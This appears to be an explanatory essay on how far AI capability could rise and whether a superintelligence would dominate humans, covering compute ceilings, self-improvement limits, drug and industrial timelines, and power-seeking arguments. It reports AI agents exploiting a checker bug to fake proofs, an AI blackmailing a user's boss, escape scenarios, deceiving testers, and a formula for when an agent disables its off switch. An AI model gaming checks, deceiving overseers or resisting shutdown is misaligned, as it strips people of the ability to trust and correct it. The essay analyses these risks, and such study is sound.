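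This would make the gap between humans and a superintelligence different in kind from the gap between gorillas and humans, since no amount of time would enable a gorilla to understand general relativity. But universality in Turing's sense concerns what a machine can calculate, which is not the same as what a mind can understand. In 1952 Turing played a game of chess by following his own program on paper, taking about half an hour per move. A person could follow a modern chess program in the same way. If the program examines ten million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's work would take the person 19 years. The person would end up with a superb move but might not understand why it was good.

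The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a recent test of Deutsch's view. A person can understand each line of its code, but reading all 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. Deutsch could answer that a good explanation would be much shorter and that people will eventually find one. They may well, but logicians have known since the 1930s that, in any fixed system of axioms, some short theorems have only extremely long proofs.

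Even if Deutsch is right that machines could never understand anything humans couldn't, they could still be far faster and have far more memory, so his claim puts no useful limit on what they can do. A mind that needed an hour to discover general relativity would have an enormous advantage over one that needed ten years, although both would understand the result.

### How much room is left in computing?

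Forethought, a research organisation, made what it calls a rough estimate of the distance to the limits. It measured this distance in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, and counted three kinds of improvement.

| Source of improvement | Room left (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 |
| Better chips | About 6 |
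| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | About 14 |
| **Total** | **About 23 to 32** |

Forethought bases its software estimate on human learning. It assumes that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, the model would need 100,000 times as many as a person, so software could improve by at least that factor.

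Brains are probably not the best possible learners either. People spend little time studying, much of what they hear and read teaches them nothing, and brains could only evolve within the limits of the energy a body can supply. Forethought cites an estimate that these inefficiencies add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Both parts of this estimate are weak. Estimates of how many operations a brain performs per second range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the figure for a lifetime could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gave babies brains that are already good at learning about faces, objects and language. Developers would have to find an equally good starting point before their software could learn as efficiently as a child.

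The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are mostly a guess about algorithms that nobody has seen. If people really learn for only one hour in 24, using all 24 would make learning 24 times faster, which is only 1.4 orders of magnitude. Better teaching material might add another one or two. The rest would have to come from algorithms much better than the brain's. Such algorithms may exist, but a widely used method can already be close to the best possible, as the Fourier transform is.

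The chip estimate is better supported because it comes from Landauer's limit, but current types of chips can provide only about two of the six orders of magnitude.

For production, Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3 percent to 10–30 percent, and that solar power could raise energy use 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude.

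The solar figure is far too high for anything people would want to build, because it would require about 60,000 terawatts, more than a third of all the sunlight that arrives at Earth. Only about half of the arriving sunlight reaches the surface, and less than a third of the surface is land. If 25-percent-efficient panels covered all the land, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present energy use. Covering a tenth of the land would supply 30 times present use, and chip production on Earth could then grow by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, instead of more than five.

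Correcting these assumptions can change the total by several orders of magnitude, but the ceiling would remain far off. Even if software could improve by only five orders of magnitude, chips by two and production by three, effective compute could grow ten-billion-fold.

It is much harder to say what a ten-billion-fold increase in computing would do for intelligence. GPT-4 probably took about four orders of magnitude more computing power to train than GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Ten orders of magnitude would be two and a half more jumps of that size, not counting GPT-4's better software. But further jumps may not bring equal gains. In an exhaustive search like the one Heylighen describes, ten orders of magnitude would let the search cover only 33 more yes-or-no factors. Genewein and colleagues think abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or only by a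 fixed amount each time it increases tenfold, or anything in between. We can therefore conclude from Forethought's numbers that computing has a great deal of room to grow, but not how high a ceiling on intelligence would be.

### Why a self-improving system might stop early

Good's intelligence explosion would seem to carry a system all the way to the top, since each machine designs a better one. Ord thinks it could easily stop much lower, and lists six ceilings:

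- the limits of intelligence itself
- resources, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and reaching others is slow
- the type of hardware, such as silicon chips
- the type of algorithm, such as neural networks
- training data, which may lack skills that people cannot put into words
- the starting system, which may have flaws that stop it before it reaches any of the other limits.

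A system could get stuck at one of the lower ceilings because it can't improve all its parts equally fast. Ord's examples differ greatly in their *generation time*, the time one cycle of improvement takes. An AI agent can rewrite its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Developing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick cycles are also most likely to run out of improvements. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold will soon find the best one for the model it has, and will then need a better model to improve further.

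Generation time also determines whether an explosion could be as extreme as some models suggest. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They themselves then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point computers would be infinitely fast. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that they have a finite sum. The gain in each cycle can be small, provided that the gains together have no upper bound.

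Real cycles can't become arbitrarily short, because training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time. If Solomonoff's researchers could never finish a cycle in under three months, speed would end up doubling four times a year. That is 16-fold annual growth, which is extremely fast but only exponential. Ord expects growth to speed up as machines take over research, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off.

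The minimum generation time limits only how fast a system improves, so any limit on how far it improves must come from something else, such as one of Ord's six ceilings. The diminishing returns in Jones's growth equation slow progress but never end it.

One possible cause is that a system can no longer tell whether a change is an improvement. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off on problems without such a check. Automatic checks can also fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick, although some agents objected. A self-improving system that learned from such false successes would get better at fooling the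 test while its real ability stopped rising.

Small improvements may also not be enough to reach a higher ceiling. Perfecting a silicon chip, for example, is not a step towards a chip made of something else. In Arthur and Polak's simulation of invention, complicated circuits appeared only when the simpler circuits leading to them were also useful. An AI could likewise reach the best possible neural network and find no useful intermediate steps from there to a better kind of algorithm, even though people or another AI might have reached that algorithm by a different route. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels of intelligence, depending on the route each took.

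Nobody knows how high the lower ceilings are. In mathematics, at least, the ceilings set by silicon chips and neural networks must be above the human level, because systems built from them have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

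## How fast could a more capable mind develop new technology?

A proof is finished once a computer has checked it, but after a new machine or medicine is designed, somebody still has to test it, build it and persuade people to use it. More intelligence can shorten some of these steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow steps matter. If thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time, and a better mind does it *k* times faster, the whole project goes

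1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* becomes, this never exceeds 1/(1 − *s*). A project that is half thinking can go at most twice as fast, and one that is 90 percent thinking can go at most ten times as fast. Pure mathematics is almost all thinking, which helps explain why AI sped it up so much in 2026.

The formula treats everything except thinking as fixed. A clever enough mind might also find ways to shorten or skip the slow steps, and people who expect very fast progress mostly expect this.

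### A drug developed with no time spent thinking

Developing a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs about $2.6 billion, according to *Trained Immunity*. Researchers first identify something in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on. They look for molecules that attach to it, improve the best ones, and test them in cells and animals before starting trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, phase II tests whether the drug works and at what dose, and phase III tests it on a much larger group.

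*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives durations for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, which add up to 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval. If the whole process takes 15 years, the work before phase I takes 4.5. The last column of the table assumes that all thinking takes no time, while physical steps take as long as they do now.

| Stage | Typical time (years) | With instant thinking (years) |
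|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal tests | 4.5 | 1 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | **10.2** |

The one year for early tests is a guess, but it can't be zero, because chemists improve a molecule by designing, making and testing one version after another, as *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes. Treating the review as pure thinking overstates the speedup, since regulators also inspect factories. Even with that assumption, the drug arrives only about one and a half times as fast.

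But trials can go much faster than usual. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A mind that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, although the design also relied on years of earlier research.

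The other steps went quickly because governments paid for factories before the results were in, the company overlapped trial phases, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Much of the usual ten years is therefore due to funding and organisation rather than biology. The trial was also quick because the virus was so common that unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill, an advantage few other trials have. Researchers testing a dementia drug, for example, have to wait while patients' memories get worse.

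Regulators can shorten the wait by accepting earlier signs that a drug works, such as a shrinking tumour. Drugs given this accelerated approval finish clinical development about three years sooner. A better mind might find more reliable early signs, but it would first need data linking them to how patients fare later.

More intelligence could increase the number of new drugs more than it shortens the time needed to develop each one. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter phase I win approval, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. If better predictions raised this to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if the first of them still took a decade to reach patients.

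### Proteins that a language model designed

AI can already do part of the earliest stage by reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that usually requires specialised biology models.

In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and the place on each where a small new protein should attach. It wrote programs that generated three-dimensional shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model proposed amino acid chains that should fold into those shapes, and others helped choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the research company Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory and found that 35, or 11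 percent, attached to their targets.

Success varied widely between targets. An immune protein called IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and another target, TrkA, for only one. It took laboratory tests to identify the 287 designs that failed.

The model also wrote amino-acid chains itself for three shapes it had not seen before, and 14 of 107 attached to their targets. Redesigning existing antibodies was easier. When OpenAI asked for new versions of the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, 128 of 182 still worked. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect that such models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI points out that two successful chains for the same new shape differed in 44 positions, which is some evidence against simple copying.

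A success rate of 11 percent is good enough for this kind of work because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an 11 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90 percent.

Drugs entering phase I trials have about the same chance of success, but each failure can take years and cost many millions of dollars. A protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a drug because it is toxic, breaks down too quickly, or has no effect on the disease.

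### Getting more from each experiment

The cost of AI reasoning is falling much faster than the cost of laboratory work. Genewein and colleagues assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost under $1,000 in ten years. A laboratory could then afford to use thousands of copies of a model to evaluate every experiment before running it.

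Careful planning can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find something. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. A cleverer researcher could do it with ten tests, all run at the same time, by numbering the chemicals in binary with ten digits and preparing one mixture for each digit. The first mixture contains every chemical whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second every chemical with a 1 in the second place, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching digit of the right chemical's number is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The researcher still has to wait for the bacteria to grow, and the method fails if the chemicals interfere with each other.

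Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies partly on supercomputer simulations to check that its old ones still work. But physicists could compare those simulations with data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. Biology is harder to simulate, because much of what happens in a cell is unknown. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that testing protein models only on computers is often of limited value, since a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

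### Robots that build robots

If experiments are slow because laboratories and factories are scarce, robots could build more of them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how, once AI can direct all physical work, including making robots, robots might build factories that make more robots, which could then build more factories. Forethought expects this to start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first. A company can copy a trained program millions of times almost at once, but would need years to make millions of robots.

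Forethought divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. Better workers, better-run firms and former office staff doing manual work might together raise output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots without their help.
3. Machines on the scale of molecules build almost anything that physics allows.

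For the second stage, Forethought compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that value went into new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The doubling time would then shrink as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought estimates from experience in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, then after about six years the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week, and there would be some 260,000 times as many as at the start. The pattern would have to hold for 18 doublings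 in a row, and a rough average from other industries is weak evidence that it would.

Forethought bases its upper limit on how fast a robot economy could grow on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complicated things can reproduce quickly. However, flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy has to start from ore.

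In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year with existing production methods. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from each other in 2017. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would have no workers. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

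Growth would start more slowly, because hardly any of the robots and automated factories exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then another two to double again. He also assumes no new inventions. Faster production could give inventors more laboratories, prototypes and computers, though it is not the same as faster invention.

### Solar power in weeks

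Energy limits how fast such an economy can grow. If a power system takes *T* days to produce the energy that went into making it, it can't grow by more than 1/*T* of its size per day, so it needs at least 0.7*T* days to double. For today's silicon solar panels, *T* is about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system meant to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. The doubling time rises to about 16 days after accounting for the factories that make the system and the time needed to build those factories.

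The calculation covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but the long supply chains for robots and computer chips could slow it. Some parts are also unproven. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours. Engineers can age materials artificially with heat or heavy use, but they need some real ageing to compare with. The risk here is small because a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent.

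Materials could run short quickly. Binder's panels contain caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 terawatts. By his count, the world now uses 18. At one doubling every 16 days, growing from 18 to 100 terawatts would take about 40 days. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that panels could work without caesium. A builder that foresaw the shortage could develop caesium-free panels in advance, but would need time to test them.

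Grilo (2026) thinks, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what industries need from each other but not whether anyone will permit the factories.

### How slowly people adopt new things

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect permission and habit to matter a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage can go only so fast, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

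Electric motors are an example of the delay. American power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but motors did not supply half the power in factories until about 1920. Most of the first factories to adopt motors replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A brilliant adviser could have suggested this in 1890, but owners would still have had to replace buildings and machines that worked.

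Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace. Using drug trials as an example, they criticise both those who ignore the trials and those who treat their length as fixed. They think people who find a bottleneck should ask how to widen it, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulations or reforming how regulators work. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

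Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. This works only if they can learn it, and training 20 times as many surgeons would take many years. He also thinks a ban would fail because some country would allow the robots and become far richer.

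Genetically modified crops fit Binder's prediction about bans. Europe has kept most of them out, but farmers in the United States and Brazil grow them widely. Nuclear power fits the prediction less well. Its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the 1990s to about 9 percent, and the countries that kept building reactors did not get rich enough to make the others follow. Binder's argument therefore depends on the profits being as large as he calculates.

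Slow adoption also delays some technologies much more than others. A new treatment has to win over regulators, hospitals and patients. A company that invents a better way to make chips can use it in its own factory as soon as it works, and a government can deploy a new weapon just as quickly.

### Working out how hard a technology is

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, predicts that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or machines that build with molecules, within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly after automating its own research. But it argues that forecasters who make such predictions have thought carefully about how capable AI will become, and almost never about how difficult these particular technologies are to develop.

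Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it precisely, such as a self-replicating probe that travels at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run, and what robots or other machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

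The drug timetable with instant thinking is a crude example. Binder's solar system example is the only public one Epoch AI knows of that states its assumptions about AI explicitly. This lets forecasters change the assumptions and see which ones matter. They also don't have to imagine how a superintelligence thinks, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something in three years, a billion cleverer ones could too.

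The method builds on *exploratory engineering*, which means using known physics to work out in detail how to build something that nobody can build yet. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart and launch probes to other galaxies is one example.

Epoch AI gives two examples that turned out well. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *u*, and the rocket's mass falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ as it burns fuel, it gains a speed of

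Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Escaping Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so, ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket must weigh *e*^(11.2/4.5), or about 12, times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of only about 1 kilometre a second, so by the same formula a rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 tonnes at launch for every tonne that escapes. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid hydrogen and oxygen before anyone had used either to fly into space.

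The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites, each above a fixed point on the equator, could relay radio and telephone signals around almost the whole world. The first such satellite was launched about 19 years later. Clarke had imagined large crewed space stations, partly because the electronics of the time needed people to replace burnt-out valves. Transistors soon made the crews unnecessary, so the technology was easier to build than his design suggested.

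Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they support its case, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. Even the successes are little help in predicting timing. Tsiolkovsky's equation was correct from the start, but nobody could have used it to work out whether the first spaceflight would take 10 years or 100.

Molecular machines are the hardest case for the method, and Cotra's prediction and Forethought's third stage both mention them. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler published detailed calculations for factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that atoms would stick to the tools meant to place them. Nobody has built such a factory, but hardly anyone has tried on a large scale, so it is still unclear whether building one would take a better design or decades of experiments,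 or whether chemistry rules it out.

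## Would a more capable system stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison with other animals suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and the same is true of gorillas and antelopes. Greater intelligence would probably be more useful to AI, since AI systems already write software and design proteins. But people also have advantages that gorillas never had.

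### Gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith's more important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. People, by contrast, choose what to train an AI system on, which behaviour to reward and whether to release the result.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes much of this difference. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, separates two claims that he thinks Bostrom runs together:

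- Progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that wants humanity extinct, and people could then do little to stop it.
- If a superintelligence wanted humanity extinct, people could do little to stop it.

Bostrom describes, for example, an AI without arms or a network connection that escapes by making its circuits emit radio waves, or by talking a guard into letting it out. Agar accepts that such stories support the second claim, but they do not support the first because they assume that the AI has a hostile goal.

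He compares the control of AI to the problem of better car batteries. In his 2016 example, nobody could yet build a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from. Electric cars passed that range within about five years. The comparison makes controlling AI look too easy, because nobody can yet read a system's aims directly, the way anyone can measure a car's range. A system that aimed to mislead its testers might behave well until the tests were over.

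Agar also expected machines to gain the ability to act in the world only gradually, which would give people time to correct them. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. The gap between answering questions and acting has since narrowed a great deal. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and fixing nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system.

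Designing a system does not guarantee control over its goals. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex, which reliably led to children until people invented contraception. Training an AI system has a similar weakness, because developers reward the system's behaviour and can only infer its goals. Unlike natural selection, however, developers can study a system halfway through training, change it and start again. They therefore have far more control than gorillas had over humans, provided that they can recognise a bad goal.

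### Technology, institutions and the power supply

The apes that the first humans met had no weapons, laws or governments, whereas people today have all of these and also own the computers that AI systems run on. Heylighen points out that data-centre staff keep the electricity flowing, and that an AI whose power failed would stop. Early humans never depended on gorillas for their food. An AI's dependence on people protects them only as long as they do those jobs, and companies have good reasons to automate them.

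Institutions protect people only if they act together. Cortés and Pizarro could not have won without local allies, and an AI system that offered one company or country an advantage over its rivals would probably find allies too.

People can also bypass cautious institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor found that courts, insurers and similar bodies mostly predict people's behaviour with simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect very fast progress, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Many had not waited for a hospital to adopt it. The forecasters think the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and they worry most about AI companies, governments and armed forces.

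### A lone machine and a society of machines

AI systems start with a culture, because they learn from billions of documents in which people recorded what earlier generations had found out. So even if culture produced most of human power, a single clever machine might not be as helpless as an explorer without local knowledge. Developers can also copy AI systems exactly, so the systems would not lose skills as small human groups do in Henrich's model.

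Heylighen objects that AI has already absorbed most written human knowledge, so further training on it will help less and less. New knowledge has to come from experiments, instruments and contact with the world, and he thinks no AI system could gather it alone. This is a good reason to expect slower progress once AI has learned what it can from existing texts, but a weaker reason to expect AI to stay behind people, because people need the same instruments and also have to wait for results.

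The relevant comparison is between human society and a large population of AI systems, rather than between one person and one machine. Carlsmith observes that the most powerful human actors are groups such as companies and countries. These groups can do far more than any one member, but human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them to some extent. A company made up entirely of machines would not be limited or guided in these ways.

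### Can people use the machines to keep up?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual ranking of species by intelligence. They argue that there is no good definition of intelligence across species, and that what matters is power, defined as the ability to change one's environment. Technology has greatly increased human power without much change in the human brain. If AI is another technology, it could make people more powerful instead of replacing them.

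The AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence is hard to define by citing *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues with seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define. It is unclear, for instance, whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Similarly, the forecasters argue, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

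This answers the objection that intelligence has no exact scale, but not the point about power, since a pilot controls a jumbo jet despite being far smaller than it.

Whether people can stay in control depends on how much they still contribute. Chess is a discouraging example. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a program could beat a program playing alone. Today's programs are so good that a human partner adds little or nothing to the choice of moves, though the person can still decide whether to play and when to stop. In business, competition may take away even that control if firms that wait for human approval lose customers to firms that don't.

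### Clever people and powerful people

The most intelligent people are generally not the most powerful, which counts against the idea that intelligence brings power. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's cognitive test for conscripts. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than the scores of about 84 percent of men. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

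Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result for prestige. Accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament differ in status, but these differences were unrelated to their test scores. The study's explanation is that family background and early advantages that compound matter more than ability near the top. The study covered only men in Sweden and measured only cognitive skills (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

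Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used very similar army data on more than 300,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. Ability rose faster with earnings near the top, and 29 percent of men in the top percentile of earnings scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the best-paid Finns scored around the 80th percentile on average, close to the Swedish figure. In both countries the best-paid men score clearly above average, but most are not among the very top scorers. Pay is also a crude measure of power, since many surgeons earn more than a cabinet minister.

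These results show that intelligence is only one of several causes of success among people. They are much weaker evidence about a far more capable machine, because the men studied differed so little. Each had a human brain, one body and 24 hours in a day, and they could all use much the same technology.

A simple model shows why the range matters. Suppose a person's power is the sum of ability and luck, where luck includes family and connections and varies twice as much as ability. Someone whose ability is *d* standard deviations above average then ends up more powerful than an average person with probability

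Φ(*d*/(2√2)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. For *d* = 1 the probability is 64 percent, not much better than a coin toss. For *d* = 10 it is 99.98 percent. A factor that hardly matters among people could therefore decide almost every contest with something far outside the human range.

The two sides disagree mainly about the model's assumption that each extra unit of ability keeps adding the same amount of power. The Swedish plateau is a small hint that it might not. Heylighen argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in politics, markets and other messy areas because the information runs out. Crime statistics can show where crimes are likely, for example, but no mind could work out from them who will commit which crime and when. But the step from chimpanzee to human brought enormous returns in the same messy world, and nobody could have predicted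 them by comparing clever chimpanzees with dull ones.

### Why power is useful for most goals

A system able to take power would not necessarily try to. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists three conditions that must all hold for Russell's gorilla problem to end in disaster. The system would have to be at least as capable as the smartest human in every field, pursue a goal that almost everyone opposes, and resist attempts to change that goal or shut it down.

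Omohundro and Bostrom argue that the last condition could follow from almost any goal. Suppose an agent expects to finish its task with probability *p* if it keeps running, and expects people to switch it off first with probability *q*. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. If it disables the switch, it succeeds with probability *p*, but pays some cost *c*, measured in the same units, for doing something it would rather avoid. Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever

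*c* < *qp*.

With *p* at 90 percent and *q* at 10 percent, the agent disables the switch if the cost is below 0.09. The formula does not include the task, so the result is the same for curing a disease and for counting blades of grass. Money, computers and allies raise *p* for many tasks, so they are worth acquiring. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it is less likely to achieve its present goal if it later pursues another.

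The formula also shows how the argument can fail. The agent may not think far enough ahead to consider the switch. Developers can try to make *c* very large by training the agent to care about obeying people. Many tasks, such as booking flights, gain almost nothing from more power. The pressure is greatest on agents with ambitious goals that take years and have no natural stopping point.

Carlsmith argues that such a failure would be worse than an ordinary accident because a capable agent that wanted to keep its power would work against every attempt to remove it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. These are personal estimates, but they show that someone can take the danger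 seriously while thinking it will probably not happen.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, argues that Bostrom's version uses a broad idea of intelligence to describe an AI's powers and a narrow one, skill at prediction and planning, to describe its goals. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into them, including people. The essay argues that the AI would need nearly the whole range of human mental abilities to outwit humanity. That range includes reflecting on one's own aims, and an agent that could do this well would be unlikely to go on caring only about paperclips.

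A commenter on the essay answered that some famous intellectuals understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still wanted terrible things. That seems right, since someone can understand a value without sharing it. The commenter added that paperclips stand in for any goal that people would find alien, and that most such goals are less silly.

### What AI systems are selected for

Heylighen thinks the fear of power-hungry machines comes from projecting human nature onto them. Animals that failed to protect themselves or compete for food left fewer descendants, so evolution produced fear, rivalry and a desire for status. Developers and customers instead keep the AI systems that are useful, which favours systems that please their users, sometimes to the point of flattery. He cites the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) to support the view that this selection would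 not create a desire for power.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks intelligence itself brings ambition. But it doesn't answer the argument from useful intermediate goals, which applies to any agent that plans and has an unfinished goal, whether or not it desires power.

Heylighen has a separate answer to that argument, which extends his point about the combinatorial explosion. He argues that a machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust and termites. A language model would instead take steps that seem plausible given what humans have written, and feeding people into a paperclip factory would never seem plausible.

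However, an agent can notice an off switch without having a complete list of obstacles. Being unable to foresee every obstacle also makes general resources more valuable, which is why companies keep cash in reserve. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects training and safeguards to prevent such behaviour, and they may, but then safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

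Another weakness of selection for usefulness is that users can reward only what looks useful to them, and some users want power themselves. A system with no ambition of its own could still help a few people dominate the rest by faithfully serving a dictator.

### Losing influence without a hostile machine

Humans endangered gorillas without meaning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how something similar could happen to people even if no AI system ever rebelled or sought power.

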